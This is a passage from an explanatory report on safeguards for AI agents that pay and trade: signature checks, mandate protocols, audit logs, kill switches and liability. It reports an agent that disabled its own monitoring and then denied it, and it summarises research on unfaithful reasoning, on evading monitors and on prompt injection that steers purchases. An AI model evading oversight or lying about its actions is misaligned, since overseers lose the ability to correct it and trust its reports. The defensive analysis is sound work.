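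An ordinary transfer that the wallet sends itself can pass this check if it happens immediately, as the researchers assume. But the transfer has no expiry date, so on a busy network it could go through after the mandate's deadline. The researchers recommend that when a mandate has a deadline, wallets refuse ordinary transfers and use a type of payment that enforces it.

### Why three common checks fall short

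The first common check compares the fields on the screen with what the buyer approved. It finds wrong payees and amounts, but the coffee permit passes because all its fields are correct. The fields don't show that the shop can redirect the money or that the allowance remains usable after the deadline.

The relay service in an x402 payment compares the signed payment with the merchant's request. This protects the merchant from being underpaid, but it doesn't protect the buyer from being overcharged, because the merchant wrote the request. If the buyer approved 25 USDC and the merchant asks for 250, a payment of 250 matches the request. The relay service can't detect the overcharge because it never receives the mandate.

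Simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and shows how the balances would change. It tests only one use of the signature, at one time, by the expected party. A permit passes this test because it grants an allowance, which doesn't change any balance. Some wallets also check for allowances that remain after the simulated transaction, so they detect the permit. But even these checks miss a payment authorisation that stays valid for a month too long, because the simulated payment happens today.

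### How the checks performed

You et al. built a checker called Closure that applies their test. It uses the signed data and the contract's known behaviour to work out the blockchain, the asset, the possible recipients, the most that could move and when it could move, then compares these with the mandate. For any contract that isn't on its list of contracts with known code, it uses the worst case. The checker is about 230 lines of Python, and its median decision time was at most 12 millionths of a second, so speed is not a reason to omit such a check.

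To evaluate it, the researchers generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds. Some were correct, and others had faults such as a lookalike address, the wrong number of decimal places or a deadline that was too late. The researchers then attacked the objects with 62,979 short test programs that did things such as submitting a signature twice, or waiting 30 days and then spending the rest of an allowance. The programs ran on local test blockchains, mostly with the published code of real contracts. At least one program made a transfer outside the mandate for 1,680 of the objects, and none did for the other 450.

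| Check | Unauthorised objects accepted |
|---|---|
| Fields match the mandate | 570 of 1,680 (34%) |
| Fields match and the displayed expiry is in time | 295 of 1,680 (18%) |
| Addresses are on an approved list, with no unlimited allowance | 646 of 1,680 (38%) |
| Simulation of one payment | 840 of 1,680 (50%) |
| Simulation plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 of 1,680 (38%) |
| x402 check against an honest merchant's request | 120 of 780 (15%) |
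| x402 check against a request the merchant can falsify | 690 of 780 (88%) |
| Closure | 0 of 1,680 |

Closure also accepted all 450 authorised objects. The approved-address check wrongly rejected 108 of them.

A wallet that combined the field, expiry and address checks would still have accepted 265 unauthorised objects, which vary in seriousness. Ninety are permits and similar objects whose displayed details all match the mandate. A test program used one of these, a permit for 285.09 USDC, to move the whole amount to an attacker's address 30 days after the mandate expired. Another 30 are pairs of signatures that authorise the same payment twice, as might happen when an agent retries. Another 90 become valid before the mandate starts, which is usually less harmful. The last 55 exceed the cap by a negligible sum, a few of the token's smallest units.

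The percentages don't measure how often real agents make these mistakes. The researchers chose the faults and generated 30 objects for each combination of fault and object type, so a rare fault counts as much as a common one.

The tests also show that the amount on the screen can differ greatly from the possible loss. Confusing 18 decimal places with 6 would turn 25 USDC into 25 trillion. An ERC-3009 payment of that amount fails because the wallet doesn't hold enough, but an allowance of that amount lets the spender take all the USDC in the wallet. In a test where the wallet held 2,000 USDC, each of the 90 unlimited allowances led to the loss of all 2,000.

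### How independent the tests were

Closure's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people wrote the checker and most of the attacks. If they misunderstood how a contract works, both could contain the same mistake. They tried to address this in two ways.

First, they used a fuzzer, a program that generates its own sequences of actions, to test 71 of the objects, 56 of them unauthorised. It found a forbidden transfer for 49 of the 56 and for none of the objects Closure had accepted. This is useful evidence, but the fuzzer still used the researchers' code to submit signatures and spend allowances. Most of the 7 known violations it missed required precise timing or amounts, so it could have missed similar errors in the accepted objects.

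Second, the researchers weakened Closure's rules one at a time to see whether the tests would detect each change. Of the 22 weakened versions, 15 made at least one wrong decision. Another 6 were detected because they reported the wrong reason or failed under the relaxed definition. The last version treated an enormous allowance as finite, which made no practical difference because the allowance still exceeded every cap. The tests are therefore sensitive to mistakes in the rules the researchers included, but they can't reveal a missing rule that no one thought of.

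During development, Closure and the tests sometimes disagreed. You et al. report that they checked each case against the contract's source code and always found the fault in the tests. The final agreement is therefore partly the result of debugging the tests. They also prove mathematically that Closure never accepts an unauthorised object, but the proof assumes that they described the listed contracts correctly and that ordinary transfers happen at once.

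A smaller test used x402's own payment software. The buyer had approved a payment of 25 USDC to one shop, while the software's limit was 40 USDC. Closure allowed the approved purchase, then refused to sign a payment of 25 USDC to another payee and one of 26 USDC to the approved shop. The software's limit alone would have allowed both.

### What a wallet's owner can do

An owner can get much of the benefit without Closure by allowing only the kinds of signature that can pass, then checking the fields and the expiry. In the tests, this rule accepted 175 of the 1,680 unauthorised objects (about 10%), all of them early starts, tiny overspends or duplicate payments. Its main drawback is that it also blocks the allowance to Permit2 that some x402 payments require. The owner can grant this allowance by hand, since it is harmless by itself because Permit2 needs a further signature to move anything.

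Duplicate payments need a separate solution. Closure can reject a pair of payments if it checks both together, but its guarantee doesn't cover other signatures the owner has already given. An agent could therefore obtain two 25 USDC authorisations that each comply with the same 25 USDC mandate. The gate's running total prevents this if the gate also records which mandate each signature belongs to.

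Someone also has to translate the buyer's mandate, such as "$25" to "Bean & Byte", into the address, token and number of units the wallet needs. The translation should use records the agent can't edit, because if a thief changes the shop's address in those records, a payment to the thief will pass every later check.

### How AP2 records a buyer's consent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for recording such mandates. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Version 0.2, released with the donation, added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent, according to the FIDO Alliance.

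The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides consent into two signed records. The checkout mandate covers what the buyer is buying, and the payment mandate covers how they pay. Both contain a fingerprint of the same basket, so a thief can't attach the payment to a different one. If the buyer is present, they see the final basket and approve it. If they are absent, the process has more steps:

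1. The agent drafts "open" mandates with limits, such as permitted merchants, a price range and dates.
2. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model, shows the limits to the buyer, who authorises them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.
3. The agent finds a suitable basket, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket.
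5. The merchant checks the basket against the buyer's limits. The company that supplies the card or other payment details does the same for the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

In an example from the documentation of AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an open mandate allows the agent to pay one merchant up to $200 and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds after the open mandate is created, the agent signs a closed mandate for $199. Anyone with both mandates can confirm that the payment was within the limit.

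An agent could try to use one open mandate for several baskets. AP2 forbids this unless a receipt shows that the earlier attempt failed, and it requires the software to protect those receipts from the language model. But AP2 relies on the agent's language model to obey the rule, and a prompt injection can mislead the model. AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping requests but doesn't require them to. A buyer who wants to authorize only one $200 purchase should therefore choose a company that rejects them.

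The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the price range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A programmer who followed that example could read a limit of 20,000 cents as $20,000.

AP2 identifies a payee by name and website, which must be translated into a blockchain address for a stablecoin payment. You et al. found that AP2's sample code for x402 takes the recipient and amount from the payment request, which the merchant supplies. The code signs an ERC-3009 authorisation, which is a suitable type, but a separate check must compare its fields with the mandate. They recommend that the closed mandate include a fingerprint of the exact object the wallet will sign.

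### Visa's scheme for card payments

In Visa's Intelligent Commerce scheme, the customer approves a purchase instruction, and Visa checks the agent's signature before releasing a token that substitutes for the real card number. The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), from Visa's payment services subsidiary Cybersource, describes a pilot version.

The customer first states what they want, for example black running shoes for up to $150, and confirms their identity. The agent sends an instruction that must contain a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description. It then shows the customer some options, and the customer picks a product and a card. The agent requests the card token, for a named merchant and a specific total, only after the customer has made these choices.

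| | AP2, with the buyer absent | Visa's scheme, as in Cybersource's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the final product | The agent | The customer |
| Merchant | A list of names and websites, if the mandate includes one | A preferred merchant, optional |
| Amount | A range or a total budget, if the mandate includes one | A maximum, required |
| Expiry | Recommended, as short as the task allows | Required |

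The customer's choice of product provides the human review that AP2's absent mode lacks, but the instruction can still be loose. The guide's sample sets a maximum of $10,000 and leaves the merchant field empty, while the accompanying text reads "Authorize payment to Best Buy". These are only placeholder values, but they show how a limit can appear in the text without appearing in a field. Software can easily enforce a maximum and an expiry time, but comparing a sentence with a basket takes judgment, so an operator should put every limit that matters in its own field.

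Card payments go to a merchant with an account in the card system, so a thief can't send the money to an address of their choosing, as they can with a permit. But the companies involved don't routinely share what the customer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for cards, was developing a framework to address this.

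Mastercard has a related system, Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent lets banks and merchants verify that consent. An alliance group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using both as a starting point for common specifications (FIDO Alliance).

### When the mandate itself rests on bad advice

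All these checks start from the mandate and don't test whether the buyer had good reasons to approve it. Suppose a prompt injection in a web page about coffee leads the agent to recommend Bean & Byte's $25 subscription over an identical one for $15. If the buyer agrees, the mandate names Bean & Byte with a $25 cap, and the payment passes both Closure and AP2's checks.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found that false catalogue data, tool results or messages from other agents can mislead an agent using AP2 before anyone signs. This can produce a complete set of valid mandates for a purchase the buyer didn't intend. They identified 48 threats and rated 8 of them high in at least one protocol configuration. The team had no public deployments to test yet, so these ratings don't show how often such attacks would succeed.

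AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and relies on the buyer's limits to cap the damage. This works for the coffee, where the buyer overpays by $10, but less well when the limit is large or the agent has influenced it. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate, so a misled agent can propose a $2,000 cap for a $200 purchase, and the buyer has to notice.

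Financial advice is even harder to check, because a bad investment can match the customer's wishes exactly. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a biased chatbot led most investors to choose the fund with the worse fees. Each of them could have signed an accurate mandate for that fund, with the right amount and payee. They would have had to compare the two funds' fees themselves before signing to catch the mistake.

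## Keeping records that let others reconstruct a decision

A valid mandate shows that the buyer consented to a payment, but not why the agent suggested it. If a web page steered the agent to the more expensive coffee, the page's owner can change the text afterward, and the mandate will still look valid. To find the cause, an investigator needs an audit trail, which is a record, protected against later change, that lets others reconstruct a decision and its execution.

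The software around the model has to write this record while the agent works. Running the model again later is a poor substitute because its output varies and the provider may have retired the version the agent used.

### What to record for one transaction

This invented example records a purchase of $200 of Ford shares. Times are in New York time, and the eight items are listed roughly in the order they arise.

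| Item | Entry for this trade |
|---|---|
| 1. The user's instruction | Owner, 9 November 2026, 18:20: "Buy $200 of Ford tomorrow unless there's bad news about it." |
| 2. Model and version | Provider's full model name, release of 2 October; version 14 of the standing instructions |
| 3. Data retrieved | Three news articles, with saved copies, at 09:40:03 on 10 November; a price of $10.01 at 09:40:05 |
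| 4. Tool calls | News search for Ford; price request; proposal to buy $200 of Ford; the reply to each |
| 5. Limits applied | Version 7 of the limits. Order of $200 or less: pass. No more than $1,000 in 24 hours, with $400 already used: pass. Ford on the list: pass |
| 6. Approver and what they saw | Owner, logged in by phone. Screen opened 09:41:10, accepted 09:41:52. Saved copy of the screen |
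| 7. The signed object | The exact order sent to the broker, with its unique number and the login it used |
| 8. Order or transaction number | The broker's order number; 19.98 shares bought at $10.01 at 09:41:54 |

Item 6 should never be blank. If the agent acted under delegated authority, the entry should read "no review" and name the mandate that allowed the purchase. A blank could mean either that nobody reviewed the purchase or that the record was lost.

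The saved screen and the signed object are most useful together, because comparing them shows whether the approver saw what was actually signed. At Bybit, a copy of the screen would have shown an ordinary transfer, while the signed object replaced the program controlling the wallet. The log should also include proposals that the limits or the approver refused, because repeated refused attempts to pay a stranger may explain a later one that succeeded.

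Others have proposed similar lists. The law firm Snell & Wilmer advises US brokers to log the tool calls and data requests between the instruction and the result, since a log of final outputs isn't enough to reconstruct a decision. Singapore's financial regulator proposed a framework called SAFR in July 2026. Under SAFR, a separate component approves an agent's action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed but flags it. According to Fintech News Singapore, the log then records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is only a proposal and doesn't set out what the regulator expects of firms. Algithami proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record" for agents on blockchains, so that outsiders could verify that a wallet applied its limits.

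### What a blockchain does and doesn't show

If the agent had sent $200 of USDC instead of buying shares, anyone could look up item 8 on the public ledger, and the operator couldn't edit it. The ledger shows which tokens moved, between which addresses, when, and under which key. For some wallets with several signers, it also shows who signed. If the signers each hold part of a single key, the ledger shows only one signature and doesn't identify who took part.

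The ledger doesn't show why a payment was made, on whose advice, or whether a person reviewed it. A signature looks the same whether an owner spent ten minutes checking the payment or a script signed it in a millisecond. Even giving the agent a separate key doesn't prove who signed, because an owner can use the agent's key or let the agent use theirs.

An auditor can also use the ledger to check that the operator's log is complete, by matching every payment from the wallet to a log entry. A payment without an entry means that the log is incomplete or that someone else used the key. For share trades, the auditor can use the broker's statement in the same way.

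### How linked hashes reveal a change

An operator who can edit a log can change "no review" to "reviewed by owner" after a loss. Linked hashes make such a change detectable. The software computes each entry's hash, or fingerprint, from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

In a toy version with small numbers, we compute each fingerprint by adding the entry's number to the previous fingerprint (or to 0 for the first entry), multiplying the sum by 37, and taking the remainder after dividing by 997. The first entry's number is 200, and 200 × 37 = 7,400, which leaves a remainder of 421.

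| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dollars the agent proposed to spend | 200 | 421 | 421 |
| 2. People who reviewed the order | 0 | 622 | 659 |
| 3. Dollars spent | 200 | 504 | 876 |

If the operator changes entry 2 from 0 to 1 without updating the fingerprints, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 659 instead of the logged 622. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters instead of three digits. With the toy version, someone could easily find another entry that gives 622, but nobody has published a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

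However, the operator can also recalculate every fingerprint after the change. The log then reads 421, 659, 876 and is consistent, so only someone who recorded 504 beforehand can detect the change. Someone other than the operator, such as an auditor or the customer, must therefore hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, or the operator can publish it on a blockchain. Without such a copy, nobody but the operator can confirm that the logs behind the Lobstar Wilde explanation are unchanged.

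If the operator sends the hash only once an hour, it can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. For large payments, the approval gate could wait to sign until the outside holder confirms receipt of a hash that covers the approval. The operator then couldn't invent the approval after the payment went out, although each payment would take slightly longer.

Linked hashes can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a faulty program records "reviewed by owner" for every payment, the hashes will preserve the false statement. The system that logged the approver in should therefore write the approval entry, and the agent shouldn't be able to create or change that entry.

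### Why an agent's own explanation is not enough

An agent's own explanation of why it bought something is the easiest to get, but it is just more text from the same model and can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but it can leave out what drove the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned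 the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length wasn't a sign of honesty.

Both models have successors, and a quiz question is easier than most financial tasks. A model can often answer one without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may have little effect on the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Models that had to reason in writing to solve a problem had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor without substantial help. Written reasoning is therefore worth keeping, especially for complicated decisions, but an investigator should treat it as a lead to check against the other records.

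The saved inputs make such a check possible. Suppose the agent wrote that it bought Ford because of strong sales, but item 3 shows that it also read a page with a hidden instruction to buy Ford. The investigator can run the same model version 50 times with that page and 50 times without it. If it buys Ford 48 times with the page and 6 times without, the page had a large effect, whatever reason the agent gave. The investigator needs a saved copy of the page itself, because its address may now lead to something else.

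### Which records the law requires

The SEC's Rule 17a-3 requires US brokers to make a record of each order, and Rule 17a-4 governs how they keep it. Under Rule 17a-3, the broker must mark an order if the broker or its staff used their own discretion to place it. A customer's AI agent is neither the broker nor its staff, so the broker apparently doesn't have to mark that agent's orders, and they can look as if the customer typed them.

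The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that brokers can keep electronic records in two ways. They can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or a system that can re-create the original record and that logs every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. Neither method requires linked hashes. Brokers must also produce records promptly and, if the SEC asks, in a format that common software can read.

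It is less clear whether a prompt counts as a record. As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA, which oversees US brokers, had decided. According to Saurack's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), the disagreement is over whether a prompt is more like an internet search, which brokers haven't had to keep, or a message to a colleague, which they have. Legal advisers are telling firms to keep prompts and outputs for now. Firms must keep most business records for at least three years. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned to propose clarifying or removing the test for which communications brokers must keep.

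FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's report for 2027 also suggests keeping detailed activity logs for agents and keeping agents out of trading and payment systems altogether. Keeping agents out of those systems leaves a firm with far fewer transactions to reconstruct.

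US regulators also have the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders for shares and options from one firm to another. It can show where the $200 Ford order went, but not which articles the agent read. In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the database from 29 exchanges and associations. Brokers would report substantially the same data as now, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), so the database still wouldn't show what the agent read.

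EU investment firms must keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years. The transaction reports they send to regulators must identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. This requirement is closer to what an investigator of AI trading needs than anything in the US rules, but it doesn't cover decisions made outside the firm by a customer's own agent. RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, also requires firms to record each material change to their trading software and who made and approved it. A new model or a rewritten prompt can change an agent's trades as much as new code can, so firms would be sensible to record those changes in the same way.

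The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires crypto service providers to keep records of their services, orders and transactions for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. A company that only supplies wallet software and never controls the customer's keys falls outside this regulation. In the United States, crypto firms that count as money transmitters must keep information about the sender and recipient for transfers of $3,000 or more, generally for five years. Neither set of rules expressly requires a firm to keep an AI agent's prompts or the web pages the agent read.

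An individual who runs an agent with their own money has few record-keeping duties beyond tax, but they need a log to find out why money went missing.

### Do the EU AI Act's logging rules apply?

The EU AI Act's logging rules don't cover most trading and payment agents. The Act requires automatic logs only for "high-risk" systems, and companies that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for a person's life or health insurance. It doesn't include systems that trade shares, pay suppliers or move stablecoins, and it specifically exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

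An agent that also does a listed task could be covered. If a bank's agent assesses someone's credit and then pays out the loan, the assessment is probably high-risk even though the payment isn't. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for systems on this list to 2 December 2027. The other new date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither date will bring a logging duty for an agent that only trades or pays, so its operator has no reason to wait for them.

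### Privacy, trading strategies and cost

A complete log also contains much that a thief would want. The instruction may mention a customer's debts or divorce, and the tool calls may contain account numbers. FINRA warns that agents working with sensitive data may store or disclose it unintentionally. Saurack notes that the SEC's privacy rule requires brokers to notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data, even if the breach happened at a supplier. A broker may therefore have to notify customers when a log held by an AI company is breached.

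Logs can expose trading strategies too. If an agent's instructions are to sell a large holding when the price falls below $9, a competitor who reads them can sell first. This risk justifies restricting access to the log, but not going without one, because the instructions already exist in the agent's settings.

Storage is cheap for a small operator. If each of 200 daily transactions produces 100 kilobytes of text (roughly 16,000 words), three years of records take up about 22 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs less than 50 cents a month. Screenshots and long web pages could make the records 100 times larger, but storage would still cost less than $50 a month. Staff time costs more, because someone has to search the records and remove private details before showing them to anyone.

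The burden is more serious for large firms and markets. The SEC has proposed overhauling the Consolidated Audit Trail, partly to cut costs, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry, has asked the SEC to clarify which communications its members must keep and to protect firms that follow a defined procedure. SIFMA's members would save money under narrower rules, but SIFMA is right that a firm can't reliably comply with a duty whose scope is unclear.

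Splitting the log resolves much of the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy. The main log can hold the limits, the approval, the transaction number and a hash of everything else. The prompts, web pages and screens go into separate encrypted storage, which two people must open together. Once the firm no longer needs a customer's conversation and no law requires keeping it, the firm can delete it without breaking the chain of hashes. The firm should add a random number to each private entry before hashing it, and store that number with the entry. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry such as "sell at $9" and confirm the guess by comparing its hash with the one in the main log.

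Once an operator deletes its records, nobody can investigate what the agent read. It could reasonably delete the web pages behind a five-cent data payment after a few months but keep everything behind a $10,000 transfer for years.

### A test for the records

An operator can test its records by giving them to someone who didn't build the system and can't question its staff or the agent. The test is whether that person can tell within a day if a human reviewed a given transaction.

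1. Choose 20 transactions from bank statements, broker statements or the ledger. Choosing from the operator's own log would hide any transaction it left out.
2. Include some that a person reviewed and some that nobody did, and keep independent evidence of which is which.
3. For each one, have the outsider find the log entry and check its hash against the copy held elsewhere.
4. Have them compare the saved screen with the signed object, and check the approver's login and the time of approval against a system the agent can't edit.
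5. Ask for one of three answers: "reviewed", "not reviewed" or "can't tell". Count "can't tell" as a failure.

A monthly report or an approved spending policy isn't enough to count a transaction as "reviewed". If the only evidence of review is the agent's note that "the user confirmed", the correct label is "can't tell".

The outsider should also report how long the screen was open. At Citigroup, the timestamps were far better evidence of the quality of the trader's review than the click on "OK" was. In the Ford example, the owner had the screen open for 42 seconds, which is plausibly enough time to read a few lines but doesn't prove that they read them.

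Twenty correct answers would be a good start, though the records could still fail for up to 14% of transactions (at 95% confidence). A single "can't tell" is often more informative, because the operator can look for the missing record and fix whatever failed to save it.

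## Stopping, reversing and paying for wrong transactions

An owner who sees in the log that an agent has paid the same $200 invoice four times should stop further payments before investigating the cause, because the agent may be about to pay it again. Knight Capital's technicians made matters worse by trying to repair their router while it was still trading.

### The response, in order

1. **Stop new transactions.** Use a control outside the agent, such as the broker's disconnect button or the gate that signs payments. An instruction typed into the chat depends on the component that has just failed.
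2. **Cancel open orders.** Start with those that would add risk, such as purchases. Leave a stop-loss in place until someone has decided what to do with the shares it protects.
3. **Revoke keys and allowances.** Cancel the agent's access tokens, remove its key from any smart account and set its token allowances to zero. Nobody can revoke the private key of an ordinary wallet, so if the agent held one, move the remaining money to a new wallet.
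4. **Establish what is still exposed.** Get the balances, positions and permissions from the broker, the bank and the ledger. The agent's own account of them may be wrong. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, a guide from a comparison site, describes a December 2025 study in which a trading agent believed it still held a position it had sold, and based further decisions on it.
5. **Preserve the records.** Copy the conversation, the logs and the settings before anyone restarts, updates or deletes the agent.
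6. **Seek reversal.** Give the bank, broker or card company the transaction number and say exactly what went wrong. "Duplicate", "wrong payee" and "unauthorised" can lead to different procedures with different deadlines.
7. **Notify.** Tell the people whose money or data is affected, the insurer, and the police or a regulator where the law requires it. Use the official channels. Robinhood's agreement for employees who tested its agent warns that the agent doesn't log or pass on complaints typed into the chat.

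This order suits one person working alone. If two people are available, the second should request reversals immediately, because a recall request is most useful while the money is still in the recipient's account.

### Building a kill switch

A kill switch immediately stops a system from sending further transactions. The EU's RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every trading venue. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order belongs to, so they can stop one without stopping the rest.

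The best place for a payment agent's off switch is the gate that holds the signing key. Once someone switches the gate off, it signs nothing, whatever the agent proposes. Shutting down the model is less reliable, because a scheduler may restart it, a second copy may be running elsewhere, and payments may already be waiting in a queue.

Anyone on the team should be able to use the switch without asking permission, since a false alarm usually only delays a few payments. Restarting should require two people and an explanation of what went wrong. The agent should have no credential that can turn the gate back on.

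Some exchanges also offer a timer that the trading program has to keep renewing. If the program crashes or loses its connection, the timer runs out and the exchange cancels the program's open orders. The timer doesn't help against an agent that is running normally but doing the wrong task, because that agent keeps renewing it. Market-wide trading halts don't help either, since they respond to market conditions, not to one customer's mistake.

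If an agent sends $200 a minute to a wrong address and its owner needs ten minutes to notice, find a phone and log in to switch it off, the loss is $2,000. A daily cap limits losses even while the owner is asleep, but the owner still needs an off switch to stop an agent that trades badly within its limits.

The owner should test the switch while the agent is making harmless $1 payments, and measure the time between using the switch and the last payment leaving. The owner should also check that cancellations still work when the switch is off.

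### What disconnecting an agent leaves in place

According to Finder, every platform it compared lets users disconnect the agent with one tap. This ends the agent's access to the account, but the broker can still fill orders it has already accepted. Under Robinhood's employee-test agreement, disabling the agent stops new instructions but "does not cancel, reverse, or unwind" orders that Robinhood has received, and the user remains bound by them.

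This invented example shows what an owner might find after disconnecting an agent that used a brokerage account and a wallet holding 1,500 USDC.

| What the agent left behind | What can still happen | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 of Ford shares | The price falls | Decide whether to sell |
| An open order to buy $200 more at $9 | It fills if Ford drops to $9 | Cancel it at the broker |
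| A weekly $200 purchase saved at the broker | It repeats every week | Delete the schedule |
| A signed 200 USDC payment, valid until Friday | The payee collects it | Cancel it on the blockchain or move the money |
| An unlimited allowance for a trading contract | The contract withdraws all the USDC | Set the allowance to zero |

The signed payment and the allowance draw on the same 1,500 USDC, so the wallet can lose at most 1,500 today, not 1,700. The allowance also puts any later deposits at risk. The wallet can cancel an unused x402 authorisation of the usual type through the USDC contract, but the payee could still submit the payment before the cancellation goes through.

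Disconnecting an agent can also leave a trade half finished. If the agent has bought shares but not yet bought an option to protect against a fall in their price, stopping it leaves the owner with unprotected shares. This risk makes it worth checking the positions immediately after stopping the agent, but it seldom justifies letting a faulty agent continue.

### What can be undone

| Transaction | Who can undo it | Main condition | Time limit |
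|---|---|---|---|
| Order that hasn't filled | The customer | None | Until it fills |
| Filled US share trade | The exchange | A price clearly out of line with the market | The broker normally has 30 minutes to ask |
| US credit card charge | The card issuer | Unauthorised, wrong amount or not delivered as agreed | Written notice within 60 days of the statement |
| US bank payment through ACH | The sender, through its bank | Duplicate, wrong amount or wrong recipient | Five banking days after settlement |
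| US wire or instant payment | The receiving side | It agrees to return the money | No guaranteed period |
| UK Faster Payment sent in error | The recipient's bank | The recipient doesn't object | The sender's bank acts within two working days; the return can take 20 |
| Stablecoin transfer | Nobody; the issuer can freeze the tokens | Usually a court order or a request from the authorities | Before the recipient moves them |
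| Ordinary blockchain transfer | The recipient | They choose to return it, or a court makes them | None |

**Share trades.** Since 2022, US exchanges have reviewed regular-session trades only in a few situations, such as a technical fault, because price bands already block orders far from recent prices. Outside regular hours, a trade in a share priced at $25 or less qualifies for review only if it was at least 20% away from the reference price. If an agent pays $11 at seven in the morning for a share with a reference price of $10, the trade stands because the difference is only 10%.

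**Card payments.** In the US, the card issuer has to settle a billing dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. The customer can also dispute a charge they authorised if the shop doesn't deliver. This makes a credit card a much safer way for an agent to shop than a bank transfer. But if the agent buys the wrong shoes from an honest shop, the customer depends on the shop's returns policy.

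Bank transfers are harder to recover. ACH, the US system that carries most payroll and bill payments, lets a sender reverse an error, but this may fail if the recipient has emptied the account. Once the receiving bank has accepted a US wire, the sender can get the money back only if that bank agrees. In the UK, a bank must make reasonable efforts to recover a transfer sent to the wrong account number, but it doesn't have to succeed.

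**Stablecoins.** Circle, which issues USDC, freezes addresses mainly when the law or a court order requires it, so a victim's email is unlikely to be enough. Getting an order may take days, while a thief needs only minutes to exchange USDC for a token nobody can freeze. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens, but it doesn't give someone whose agent paid the wrong address a right to a refund.

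### Who pays under the platforms' terms

Brokers' terms place nearly all of the loss on the customer. Robinhood tells customers who connect outside agents that they "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents", and that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents (Robinhood). Finder reports similar terms at three competitors. Webull supplies its tools "as is" and makes customers responsible for checking every order, while Public and SoFi leave customers to judge whether a strategy is suitable.

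Robinhood also maintains that supplying an agent isn't financial advice. In its agreement for employee testers, Robinhood argues this for the agent it hosts itself on the grounds that an outside company's model writes the output, Robinhood doesn't endorse it, and the agent carries out strategies the user configured and authorised. On this view, Robinhood is still an ordinary broker taking orders from a customer who makes their own decisions. The terms for customers may differ.

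That description fits an instruction to buy $200 of Ford better than an instruction to build a portfolio. When a customer asks for a portfolio, they supply a goal and the agent picks the shares, which is much of what an adviser does. US law lets brokers give advice without registering as advisers if the advice is incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special payment for it. But the SEC said in 2019 that this exception generally doesn't cover a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account. Robinhood's corporate group already includes a registered adviser that manages customers' portfolios.

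LexBlog says it is unsettled whether such a system gives "investment advice" and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool. It expects the SEC may answer case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation. A disclaimer can't settle the question, because US securities law voids contract terms that waive a firm's duties under that law.

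There is a good argument that a firm which supplies and profits from an agent owes its customers more than these terms offer. The firm chooses the model, tools and default settings, which customers can't inspect, and it can fix a fault for every customer at once. Robinhood also earns money from customers' trades, so an agent that trades too often can be profitable for Robinhood while losing the customer money.

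A broker can't insure its customers against bad investments, because a customer could then tell the agent to gamble, keep any winnings and make the broker cover any losses. It would be fair for customers to bear losses from the market and from their own instructions, and for the broker to bear losses from faults in its own system. For example, the broker should pay if an approval setting is on and the agent trades without approval.

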